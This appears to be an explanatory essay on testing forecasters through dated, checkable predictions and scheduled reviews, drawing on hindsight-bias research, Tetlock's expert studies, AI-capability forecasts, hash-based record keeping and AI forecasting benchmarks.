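# Testing Forecasters with Dated Predictions and Scheduled Reviews

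## Why a prediction needs a date and a review

A dated prediction is a statement, recorded before anyone knows the outcome, that something will or will not happen by a named date. On a later review date, fixed in advance, somebody compares the prediction with what happened. Psychologists have used this method since the 1980s to measure how well experts predict events in their own fields, at first mostly in politics and economics. It has since spread to artificial intelligence (AI), where experts disagree widely about the near future and many of their older forecasts have now come due.

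Suppose one speaker on a panel in 2017 thinks that AI systems will do a large part of ordinary office work within five years, and another thinks that progress will stall well before that. After an hour of argument, neither has changed their mind, and they agree to meet again in 2022 to see who was right.

The agreement adds no evidence about AI, but it requires each speaker to name something the other could look up in 2022. In trying to do so, they may find that they expect much the same events and only describe them differently. If they do expect different events, each has accepted in advance that a particular outcome will count against him. The agreement also sets a deadline. Without one, the optimist can say in 2022, and again in 2027, that the change is coming soon.

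One standing arrangement of this sort is the AI100 series, which includes *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021). Every five years, for at least a hundred years, a panel of AI researchers is to report on the field. It is rarer to survey the same people again. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) recontacted machine-learning researchers who had answered an earlier survey and matched 49 of them with their own answers from three years before. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had done this with AI forecasters before. Comparing old opinions with new ones shows only who has changed their mind, so a review has to compare the old opinions with what happened.

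### What goes wrong when people judge from memory

The first problem is vague wording. If the optimist said in 2017 that AI would "transform" the office by 2022, both speakers can arrive at the second meeting convinced that they won. Resolving a prediction means settling whether it was true or false or, if the forecast was a number, what the number turned out to be. Nobody can do that with "transform" unless the speakers have resolution criteria, which are written rules for what will count as the event and which source will be used to settle it. Even "in 2022" leaves room for dispute. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November of that year, so speakers meeting in spring would have had rather different evidence from speakers meeting in December.

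People also recall hits and forget misses. Someone who makes twenty predictions, each with an even chance of coming true, will be right about ten times. By choosing which predictions to cite, the forecaster can claim foresight, and a hostile critic can make the same forecaster look incompetent. Only the full list protects against both, so a track record means all of a forecaster's resolved predictions.

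The third problem, hindsight bias, is harder to notice in oneself. It is the tendency, once people know an outcome, to remember having thought it more likely than they did. In a study reported in *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974, published as a journal article in 1975), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth gave students at two Israeli universities fifteen possible outcomes for each of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. One outcome was that Nixon would meet Mao at least once, and another was that the Americans and the Soviets would agree on a joint space programme. The students gave each outcome a probability from 0 to 100 per cent, and nobody told them that a second questionnaire would follow.

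The researchers asked the students to write down the same probabilities again, two weeks later for some groups and three to six months later for others. Students who had forgotten a figure were to give the one they would have given on the eve of the trip. They then marked which outcomes they believed had occurred.

About two-thirds of the students misremembered mostly in the expected direction. For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters tended to recall higher probabilities than they had given. The bias was less common for events they believed had not happened, where only 57 per cent tended to recall lower probabilities, which is hard to tell from an even split. The bias also seems to have become more common with time. For events believed to have happened, 67 per cent of students showed it after two weeks and 84 per cent after several months, although that difference falls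 just short of the usual threshold of statistical significance.

On the line that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the typical answers, students who had given an outcome a 20 per cent chance remembered giving it about 61 per cent if they thought it had happened, and those who had given 80 per cent remembered about 57 if they thought it had not. One in ten of the outcomes originally given no chance at all did occur, as far as the students could tell, yet in the forecasts they remembered, hardly anything that happened had seemed unlikely. Fischhoff and Beyth worried about how this would affect learning. A person who gave an event 30 per cent and remembers 50 will conclude that he more or less expected it, and will resolve to be readier next time for things at 50 per cent, which leaves him just as unprepared for the next surprise at 30.

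Some students had missed the first questionnaire, so the researchers asked them what they would have predicted. Their answers showed much the same bias as those of students who had made predictions. Committing to a number therefore does little to protect a person's memory of it, and someone has to keep the written predictions. The students also often disagreed with one another, and with the press, about what had happened on the trips, so a review needs a written source for the outcome as much as for the forecast.

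The sample had weaknesses. All the participants were students, and only 53 per cent of those who made predictions were in class for the second round, so the researchers had to contact the rest by post. But the result has lasted. *Looking Backward And Forward on Hindsight* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2016) traces the scientific study of hindsight bias to this experiment and another that Fischhoff published in 1975. An overview by Blank and colleagues adds that Fischhoff found the same distortion in 1977 for plain facts: people who had just learned that the story of Aladdin came from Persia remembered having been surer of it than they had been. The bias affects professionals too. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence applied the Nixon experiment to intelligence analysts and observed that they rarely appear very surprised by events, or rarely allow themselves to.

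Later work by Blank and colleagues treats distorted memory as only one form of hindsight bias. Another is the feeling that the outcome was bound to happen, which a written record does not correct. A reviewer can read a recorded forecast of 30 per cent and still feel that any competent person would have said 80. In other experiments in the 1970s, Fischhoff found that people overestimate what others could have known beforehand and judge them too harshly for it. However, not every upward revision is a mistake. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls, where drawing a blue one is a good reason to think that blue had been likelier than it seemed. The error is believing that one thought so before the draw.

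### Tetlock's twenty-year test

At 30, the political psychologist Philip Tetlock sat on a committee, much like the panel of 2017, that was discussing Soviet intentions and American policy. He was by far its youngest member. According to David Epstein's article *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), he noticed that many of the eminent experts flatly contradicted one another and that counterarguments hardly moved them. He decided to collect their forecasts and wait to see how they turned out. Over about twenty years, he collected 82,361 probability estimates from 284 experts, who had more than 12 years' experience on average. He published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*.

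For each question the experts rated three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, gives examples: a government might lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, or economic growth might be below 1.75 per cent, between 1.75 and 3.25 per cent, or above 3.25 per cent. Because each question had three ratings, some writers credit the study with about 28,000 predictions rather than 82,361 (82,361 divided by three is roughly 27,450). Tetlock needed so many predictions because a short run of successes or failures may be luck.

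Tetlock scored the experts by comparing their probabilities with what happened. Among other things, this comparison measures calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 per cent chance, about 70 per cent of them happen. Tetlock's experts were overconfident. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he said that when they were roughly 90 per cent confident of something, it happened about 70 per cent of the time.

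He also compared them with baseline forecasts, which are simple rules, such as "no change" or "the trend continues", that a forecaster should beat. The crudest one in the study, the dart-throwing chimpanzee, gave all three outcomes the same chance. On average, the experts did a little better than the chimpanzee and usually worse than rules that extended past patterns into the future. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, reads the book as showing that experts forecast badly, other people forecast worse, and simple algorithms beat them both. Expertise in the particular subject helped surprisingly little, and specialists struggled to do better than well-informed people from other fields.

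Popular accounts made this sound worse than it was. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, which introduces a debate led by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, said that many experts have trouble beating even a random guess. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues object to such readings in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, a paper they wrote up in 2022 and 2023. The original study found that experts had trouble beating base rates (how often a thing has happened in the past) on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. It did not find that they were no better than the chimpanzee, and it provided no direct evidence about forecasts beyond five years. Tetlock's own remarks had encouraged the gloomier reading. In a class that Edge published in 2015, he said that on questions five years out it is very hard for anyone to do appreciably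 better than the chimpanzee, and that those who manage it still do not beat simple extrapolation. His remark is barely compatible with the paper's objection, and the 2017 panel should take it seriously because the panel chose a horizon of exactly five years.

Accuracy depends a good deal on how far ahead a forecaster predicts. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, launched a later tournament, which a team co-led by Tetlock won. Superforecasters (people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) were about as accurate 400 days ahead as ordinary participants were 80 days ahead. Tetlock and Gardner have suggested that public scorekeeping also helped in that tournament, because opinionated people grow more careful when they expect to be compared with their rivals. They may be right, but the tournament's questions reached about a year ahead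 at most, and shorter-range questions are easier, which would raise the scores with or without an audience.

### The excuses, and what a date does to them

Tetlock went back to the experts whose forecasts had failed and asked them about it. Menand reports in *Everybody's an Expert* that after the event, they routinely misremembered the probability they had given it. Those who admitted the miss often explained it away. Tetlock's chapter *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* calls such explanations belief-system defences, and his book catalogues them. A summary of the book by CXO Advisory, an investment research site, picks out three from the full list of seven, namely bad timing, the close call and bad luck.

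| Excuse | What the expert argues | What answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the timing was off | It is still coming | A written date |
| Almost right | It very nearly happened | Criteria that say whether a near miss counts |
| The conditions were not met | I said "if", and the "if" never came about | A written condition, with its own test |
| An outside shock | Nobody could have foreseen what got in the way | A probability that already allows for shocks |
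| Bad luck | I never said it was certain | Many forecasts, scored together |
| The right mistake | It was safer to err on this side | A record that keeps forecasts apart from advice |
| Politics is unpredictable | No one could have done better | A baseline, or a rival who did do better |

A written date removes only one of these excuses. If the optimist of 2017 wrote "by the end of 2022" and the thing arrived in 2024, his prediction was false, and he can no longer present it as pending. But he can fairly reply that he came closer than the colleague who expected it never to happen. Asking about several dates at once addresses this. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked experts how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. With several dates, someone who is right about the direction but wrong about the pace scores badly on the early date and better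 on the later ones.

A forecaster can often reasonably blame a failed prediction on bad luck. An event with a 90 per cent chance fails to happen one time in ten, so a single failure is almost no evidence about the forecaster's skill. Thirty failures in a hundred such forecasts are much harder to blame on luck, since only about ten would be expected. Dating the predictions doesn't solve this problem, because judging the forecaster takes many forecasts.

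"Almost right" is the most awkward of the seven, because it is sometimes true and nobody can observe what nearly happened. The last of the 25-year questions fell due in 2022, and on the real outcomes specialists had beaten generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. Tetlock and colleagues then rescored the forecasts as if certain other events had happened. The specialists' lead grew when the researchers counted Iran as having acquired the bomb before 2022, and disappeared when they supposed a nuclear war before that date. The study was small, and the researchers call it a way to start a conversation, but anyone who gives credit for near misses after the event can change who comes out ahead by choosing which near misses to count.

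## Writing a prediction that can be checked later

People can rule most fairly on near misses, and on anything else a reviewer may have to decide, before anyone knows the outcome, because neither side can yet tell whom the ruling will help. A prediction that a stranger could check years later has six parts: an event, a threshold, a date, a source for determining the outcome, a probability, and a rule for cases that the other parts don't settle.

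### The parts of a checkable prediction

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, asked what percentage of Italy's natural gas storage would be full on 15 May 2026 according to AGSI, a public database. The question specified what to measure, the date and the source, and Metaculus resolved it at 54.26 per cent. Predictions about AI are harder to word because they are usually about an ability, and people disagree about what counts as having it.

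Forecasters often get round this by naming a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which AI systems are scored. They then need to specify the test conditions as well. Suppose someone predicted in the spring of 2026 that an AI system would score at least 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, by the end of the year. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The same model scored 99.9 per cent with another harness, which Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes as closed to rival developers. On these results, the prediction is true only if scores with the second harness count.

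The writer should state whether the date refers to the event or to the day the public hears of it, because an AI company may finish a system months before announcing it. Outsiders should be able to consult the source that decides the outcome, and neither party should control it. The probability should be a number, because a reviewer can't tell whether a forecaster who wrote "we expect" meant 55 per cent or 95.

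Sources also disappear. In September 2021 Metaculus opened the question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), about a contest for chatbots posing as people. The contest had last taken place in 2019. A month later Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous, so the few people who had answered it did not learn how accurate their forecasts were.

A good fallback rule can be arbitrary, as long as it is set in advance so that nobody can choose it afterwards to suit a result. In Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize*, the closing date would move if the deadline was postponed. If two models tied, the one that cost less per task would win, and if they still tied, the organisation higher up the list of answers would win, even though list order does not measure merit. A companion question, Good Judgment Open's *What will be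 the level of accuracy achieved*, excluded the score of any disqualified model.

### What each form of forecast allows a reviewer to conclude

A yes/no forecast with a deadline is the easiest kind to resolve, but it also discards the most information, because an event that happens a month late counts the same as one that never happens.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks words some of his predictions as "no earlier than" a given year. A prediction of "no earlier than 2030" is wrong only if the event happens before 2030, so it is right even if the event never happens. A reviewer can therefore use it to show that a forecaster was too sceptical, but not that they were too hopeful.

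When a forecast is a number with a range, a reviewer can measure how far off it was. On Italy's gas, the Metaculus forecast was 54.7 per cent with a range of 53 to 56, and the answer fell inside the range. A single hit proves little, since anyone can make a range wide enough to contain the answer. The forecaster has to say how often such ranges should contain the answer, and the reviewer then needs many forecasts to check whether they do.

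The fullest form of dated prediction spreads the probability over all possible dates. In July 2025, the forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) gave a 25 per cent chance to a date before 28 December 2025, 50 per cent to one before 2 May 2027 and 75 per cent to one before 9 May 2030. A reviewer can turn this into a yes/no forecast for any day and check it before the event happens. The December date passed with the question still open, an outcome to which the forecasters had given 75 per cent. Because the forecasters keep revising, the reviewer also has to state which day's forecast is being tested. Their median was 17 October 2027 in October 2025 and 3 September 2027 a year later.

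### Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI

In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic sent policy recommendations to the White House and announced them with a forecast: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". By this it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post of late 2025, is an attempt by a sceptic to make the forecast precise enough to fail. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI with the broad abilities of a person.)

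The first difficulty was that the forecast gave no probability. Anthropic's announcement credited it to an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, but Amodei had written only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. The submission to the White House was also weaker than the announcement, saying that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Redwood's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* took the likeliest meaning to be about 50 per cent. According to a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy, Anthropic's posts then omitted the firmer claim for a while.

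The event needed work too. Amodei's essay describes millions of copies of a model, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed and more capable than the best people at anything a person can do through a computer. The author inferred three abilities from this:

- AI could carry on AI research and development with virtually no human help.
- It could do nearly all the remote work in scientific research at most companies or laboratories in most relevant fields.
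- It could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

If AI systems obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the author counts the prediction as false. That deadline allows extra time, since the author would normally read "early 2027" as the first third of the year. AI doing one of the three would be a middle case, but the author treats the automation of AI research as the minimum. Employees of AI companies could judge that fairly easily, but outsiders might have to wait if a company kept its best system private.

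A review in 2027 would come too late to be useful for planning, so the author also worked backwards to set earlier milestones. These were based on *AI 2027*, a published scenario of very fast progress that reaches roughly this level of AI in September 2027. The author judged that the world in October 2025 resembled the scenario's June 2025. The scenario's next 27 months of progress had to fit into the 17 months before March 2027, so the author shortened each stage to about 60 per cent of its length.

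| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do inside an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | The starting point |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Usually completes engineering tasks that take a person a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | Not given here | Does virtually all research engineering |
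| February 2027 | Not given here | Does virtually all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | Not given here | Powerful AI |

The author put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6 per cent, mainly because this schedule ran far ahead of the trend. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long the software tasks that a system completes 50 per cent of the time would take a human. The author extrapolated that this length would be 16 hours at the end of 2026, guessed that it would be about half that for real work inside an AI company, and so expected December 2026 to look like the March row of the table.

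Progress in early 2026 was quicker than that. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released that winter. Half of that is six hours, a little short of the March row and well ahead of the author's own schedule. The later rows are harder to check because they depend on how much AI speeds up engineers. When the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, graded that scenario, it said it really wished it had better estimates of this speedup.

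It is now late 2026 and the forecast is still open. Others have since announced AGI, but by their own definitions. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested in September that people might one day date AGI to about this time, and perhaps to GPT-6 Astra. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* declared that Astra met a definition the consultancy had published 13 months earlier, but "barely competent" is far below the forecast's standard of a Nobel Prize winner.

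Checking Amodei's description now gives mixed results. It says powerful AI can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. On 26 November 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. The same issue described AI systems as still remarkably bad at writing. If the proof holds up, the part about theorems has come true early. But Redwood's three abilities don't include proving theorems or writing novels, and by that test Anthropic has until July 2027 to be right.

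### How one narrow condition can decide a broad question

The Metaculus question on weakly general AI, opened in January 2020, has detailed resolution criteria but a different problem. An early version, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a single system to meet four conditions, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person.

One condition is a score of 90 per cent on a robust set of Winograd schemas, short puzzles that test whether the reader knows what a pronoun refers to. This should be easy to check because the test is published. Another condition requires the system to score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. The limit on training data makes this condition harder to check. Outsiders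 can observe the score but not the training data, and even developers may not know how many exams the data includes if they train on huge amounts of web text.

The system must also reliably pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize". In a Turing test, judges question a person and a machine and try to tell them apart. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a 2023 LessWrong post, the traditional final had four judges, four chatbots, four humans and four rounds of 25 minutes. A bot had to fool half the judges to win silver. If a bot were so human that every judge had to guess, it would fool at least two of the four only 69 per cent of the time, which makes "reliably" hard to satisfy. A system can also fail by knowing more than a person would, because that gives it away.

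The remaining condition is that the system learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play. A recent experiment with another game shows how many details of this condition could be disputed. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes an enthusiast's setup that paused the game while the model computed its next actions, and gave the model the character's position as well as screenshots. Without the pauses, the footage runs about two hours. A reviewer could probably accept the pauses, because the condition limits the "equivalent" of real-time play, but the position data would break the requirement to learn from the screen.

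All four results must come from one "unified" system, which should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress in the game. A developer's credible statement that its system can do all this is enough to resolve the question. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing vote on it.

All four conditions must hold, so the last one to be met sets the date. Observers disagree about which one that will be. The LessWrong post argued in 2023 that the Turing test was the hardest, because it is the only condition in which an opponent looks for the system's weak points. By February 2026, according to Blockchain News, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick thought that only the Atari game remained. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* likewise says the question is still open because of the game and the requirement for a unified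 system. The reason may simply be that no developer has bothered to run a current model on an old game and announce the result.

The forecasters seem to agree, since in late October 2026 they put a quarter of their probability on dates before 23 September, which had already passed. That makes sense because the criteria set the resolution date at the first public description of a system that judges later accept. A good part of the forecast is therefore about how the judges will rule, and anyone who quotes the median as the date when AGI will arrive is misreading it.

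### Finding questions that divide the two camps

Well-written criteria do little to separate two forecasters who expect the same result. Suppose an optimist gives an event an 80 per cent chance and a sceptic gives it 20. If it happens, the evidence favours the optimist by four to one (80 to 20), and if it doesn't, the evidence favours the sceptic by the same ratio. If they had instead given it 95 and 90 per cent and it happened, the evidence would favour the optimist by only about 1.06 to one.

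When the real dispute is about something decades away, the outcome of the near-term event must also change what people believe about the distant one. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for questions that would do this. It recruited 22 people who disagreed about the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The concerned group had 11 specialists, and the sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two specialists. Over eight weeks they read, debated and proposed questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would, on average, most change their estimates of that chance. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

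Neither side persuaded the other. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would report that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A yes would move the sceptics, who gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration, while a no would reassure the concerned group, because there would have been years of progress without such a finding. But the institute expected one of its top questions to close only about 5 per cent of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair. Near-term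 economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which people argue about constantly, did not usefully divide the camps.

This is partly because a consistent forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities she may hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each. Someone at 0.12 per cent can therefore allow at most a 0.6 per cent chance (0.12 divided by 20) of later being at 20 per cent or above. If she thought a single question had a good chance of moving her that far, her probability would already be higher. The institute makes the same point when it says that probably no single question would settle much between people who disagree a lot.

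The groups also disagreed more about when things would happen than about whether they would. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30 per cent to a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40 per cent. The sceptics expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the concerned group expected this in 2045. Little that happens by 2030 can show which date is more accurate. The group was small, and the project's funder and the effective altruism community had suggested the concerned participants. Other people might therefore find better questions, and the institute has invited them to try.

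### Bundles and milestones

Many people distrust precise questions because they seldom measure what people care about. The weakly general AI question has this problem, since nobody's view of the future depends on *Montezuma's Revenge*. But loosely worded predictions are hard to grade. The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review that publishes predictions for the following year, graded ten of its predictions from 2025 as two hits, three misses and five "partials", so half were judged neither true nor false. One of its open predictions for the coming year is listed simply as "AGI 2027".

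A forecaster can do better by asking several narrow questions about the same broad topic and resolving each separately. If Metaculus had split its four conditions into four questions, someone who expected quick progress in language and slow progress in games would have received credit for both, and a reviewer could have seen where AI was ahead of expectations and where it lagged. One odd clause also could not have delayed the whole result. But the questions should not all depend on the same thing. Five benchmarks that rise together provide little more information than one. The Forecasting Research Institute admits that it did not ask how its own questions were correlated, so it cannot say how people would react to several answers at once.

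Milestones spread the questions over time instead. Anthropic's forecast had an early one in March 2025, when Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. As far as Redwood's author could tell, this had not come true on time, but the author thought it a poor milestone anyway. AI was already writing a good deal of Anthropic's code when employees estimated that they were working only 20 to 40 per cent faster. A milestone has to track what matters for the final prediction, which here was useful output, even if that is hard to measure.

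Even careful writers can leave a prediction ambiguous. In a footnote, Redwood's author expected annualised "AI company revenue" of around $100 billion by the start of May 2027, but didn't say whether this meant one company or all of them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #190*, gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. The forecast looks too low if it meant the whole industry, but it is still open if it meant a single company.

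The post specifies more carefully how its author would respond to the milestones. If the June 2026 row came true, the author would raise the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6 to about 15 per cent. If 2026 instead went as the author expected, the author would want Anthropic to admit its error and publish new predictions. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard*, which grades an essay that forecast AGI by 2027, similarly states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict. Commitments like these make it harder to explain a milestone away once its date has passed.

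A dated prediction commits only the people who make it. The schedule in the table is a sceptic's reconstruction of what Anthropic ought to expect, and it assumes fairly smooth progress. If AI misses those milestones, Anthropic can reply that it never set them, or that it was counting on a late breakthrough. Before the first date arrives, Anthropic and the sceptic should agree in writing on the milestones and on how much each result would change their views.

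## Keeping the record and fixing the review date

Written terms settle an argument only if both sides can show, years later, what they agreed and when, and if someone remembers to check the prediction.

### Proving that the forecast came first

The simplest way to prove that a prediction existed by a certain date is to publish it. A printed journal carries its date, and nobody can recall every copy to alter it. A web page is weaker evidence, because its owner can change the text or the date without telling anyone. A copy held by a third party solves this problem. For example, the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine stores web pages on request and records the time of each capture. The capture shows that the text existed by then, though not when the author wrote it. Forecasting platforms also log each change a forecaster makes to a probability.

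Web addresses can also stop working. In 2011 the web designer Jeremy Keith bet Matt Haughey, who created the discussion site MetaFilter, that the address of Keith's prediction would no longer work in eleven years. The bet came due in February 2022, as Avoision noted in *An Old (Long) Bet Comes Due* (2022), and Haughey won because the address still worked.

Some forecasters have good reasons not to publish. A company's forecast may reveal its plans, and a forecast of a bank run may help to cause one. These forecasters can use a cryptographic hash to prove the date of a text while keeping it secret. A hash function turns any file into a short string that looks random but is always the same for the same file. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the string has 64 characters. Changing the word "hello" to "Hello" changes the start of the string from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical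 way to recover the file from its string, or to find two files that give the same string.

The procedure has six steps:

1. Write the forecast in a plain text file, with the exact wording, the dates, the probability and the forecaster's name.
2. Add a long string of random characters. Without it, someone who guessed the wording could hash all 101 versions, from 0 to 100 per cent, and see which one matched.
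3. Run SHA-256 on the file.
4. Publish the 64 characters somewhere that dates them independently, such as a newspaper notice or an archived web page.
5. Keep the file, and a spare copy, exactly as it is. Even one extra space would change the result.
6. On the review date, publish the file, so that anyone can run SHA-256 on it and compare the result with the published string.

A match shows that the text existed when the forecaster published the string and has not changed since, but the forecaster may also have sealed other forecasts. Ten yes/no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so someone could publish a hash for each set and reveal only the set that turned out correct. Forecasters should announce how many forecasts they have sealed, and reviewers should count any that stay sealed as misses.

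### Testing AI systems on questions already resolved

Establishing that a forecast came before its outcome is harder when the forecaster is an AI system. Developers don't want to wait a year for every test, so they often use questions that have already resolved, a method known as backtesting. The system is supposed to use only information from before the outcome, but its training data may include reports of what happened. If it can search the web, it may also find an article that the publisher updated later without changing its date.

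Telling a system to ignore what it knows does not solve the problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* measured accuracy with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. It found a 52 per cent gap between models told to pretend ignorance and models that lacked the information. People have similar trouble because of hindsight bias.

Leakage can decide a close contest. In 2024 Phan and colleagues reported that their system had narrowly beaten the Metaculus crowd on 177 resolved questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952 (lower is better). The researcher Danny Halawi then tried different questions and could not reproduce the result. Google sometimes misdates articles, so the system may have read about outcomes it was supposed to predict. The system's lead also depended on a statistical correction to its probabilities, which the researchers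 did not apply to the crowd's. Without the correction, the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd.

AIA Forecaster, a later system, had a reported score of 0.108 on resolved questions, against 0.111 for the median superforecaster. Its developers estimated that leaks affected 1.65 per cent of its search results. They also tested it on 64 open questions in August 2025, but said these were too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market's.

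Testers can rule out leakage by collecting forecasts before anyone knows the answers. Metaculus did this in four quarterly contests between mid-2024 and mid-2025. A team of its best human forecasters beat a team of the best bots each time, although one of the four leads could have been due to chance. In May 2026 Metaculus still ranked those forecasters above every individual bot, and it did not consider the backtests conclusive evidence that any bot had matched superforecasters.

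Two months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gave a more favourable result. In a test on open questions, several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecaster median on questions from prediction platforms. These questions are often about one-off events, so they test judgement more than the ability to look up data.

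This is better evidence than a backtest, but the Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. A test for a difference in accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data are consistent with either no difference or a modest one. The institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026, which should make the comparison more reliable.

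Backtests remain useful for choosing between versions of a system, as long as developers use only questions that resolved after its training data ended and restrict its searches to older material. Some systems tuned this way later did well on open questions. But a developer who claims that a system can forecast should report its record on open questions.

### Reunions, yearly posts and institutions

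The imaginary panel of 2017 closely resembles a real one from that year. The journalist John Markoff moderated a discussion between the computer scientists Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Kai-Fu Lee, who had become a technology investor. Lee had just given a talk with dated predictions. According to the transcript in Sinovation Ventures' *The Future of AI*, Markoff praised his courage and told him, "we'll come back in 2022 and see how you're doing."

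A reviewer would have had trouble checking much of what the panellists then said. Thrun believed that software could automate anything repetitive in offices, but he gave no date. Lee said that Wall Street traders and call-centre agents were "completely going to be gone", but he gave no date either. He expected the bubble in Chinese AI companies' valuations to come to a head in 6 to 12 months, but he didn't say how far prices would have to fall for the prediction to count as correct. Ng declined to say whether progress was exponential. Markoff named a year for a reunion, but it also needs a day, an organiser and a list of what to check.

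*Artificial Intelligence in 2027* (Gini, Agmon and colleagues, 2018) summarised another 2017 panel, in which four researchers told a conference about AI ten years ahead. The title gives the year for the review. They said they were concerned less with prediction than with open problems, but a reviewer in 2027 can still check a few claims. Noa Agmon, for example, expected no general-purpose robots within ten years, and thought robots would probably take much longer than that to manage tasks such as running five kilometres.

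A yearly post is easier to arrange because it takes only one person. Rodney Brooks reviews his predictions every January, and the State of AI Report grades its own each year. Readers come to expect the post and can notice if it is missing. However, these forecasters are grading themselves and may stop when they lose interest.

An institution can carry on after its founders leave. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly expert panel called LEAP and plans to review its 2022 tournament for a second time in 2030. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, has the longest plan. It began in 2014 with an endowment at a university, so it does not need to raise new money for each report. A standing committee appoints a panel every five years. The first panel reported on 1 September 2016 and the second, with 17 members, in September 2021, so the third report should follow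 in autumn 2026.

The committee gave the 2021 panel two tasks that connect one report to the next. It suggested standing questions for later panels to answer again, and the report includes twelve of them. It also asked the panel to reflect on the 2016 report and indicate what had and had not changed, which the panel did in annotations. AI100 traces the idea to its founder, Eric Horvitz, who observed that it takes at least two points to define a line.

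The panel could meet that request by describing how the field had changed, without scoring its predecessors' forecasts. Many of those forecasts were not yet due, because the 2016 report looked ahead to 2030. The two reports are also harder to compare because the first dealt with typical North American cities and the second with people and societies worldwide. A new panel has less reason to defend old forecasts, but it may not know what the earlier panel meant by an ambiguous sentence. AI100 could make later reviews much easier by having each panel leave a short list of dated predictions for the next one.

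### Bets

A bet gives at least one person a reason to remember the review date. Since 2002 the Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that promotes long-term thinking, has run Long Bets, a public register of predictions and wagers. Anyone can pay $50 to publish a prediction under their real name, along with an argument for it, and the foundation promises to keep it accessible permanently. Anyone else can then challenge it. A bet must run for at least two years, and each side must put up at least $200 at the start. The money goes to a charity the winner chooses. The bettors decide who won if they are alive and agree. Otherwise the foundation decides.

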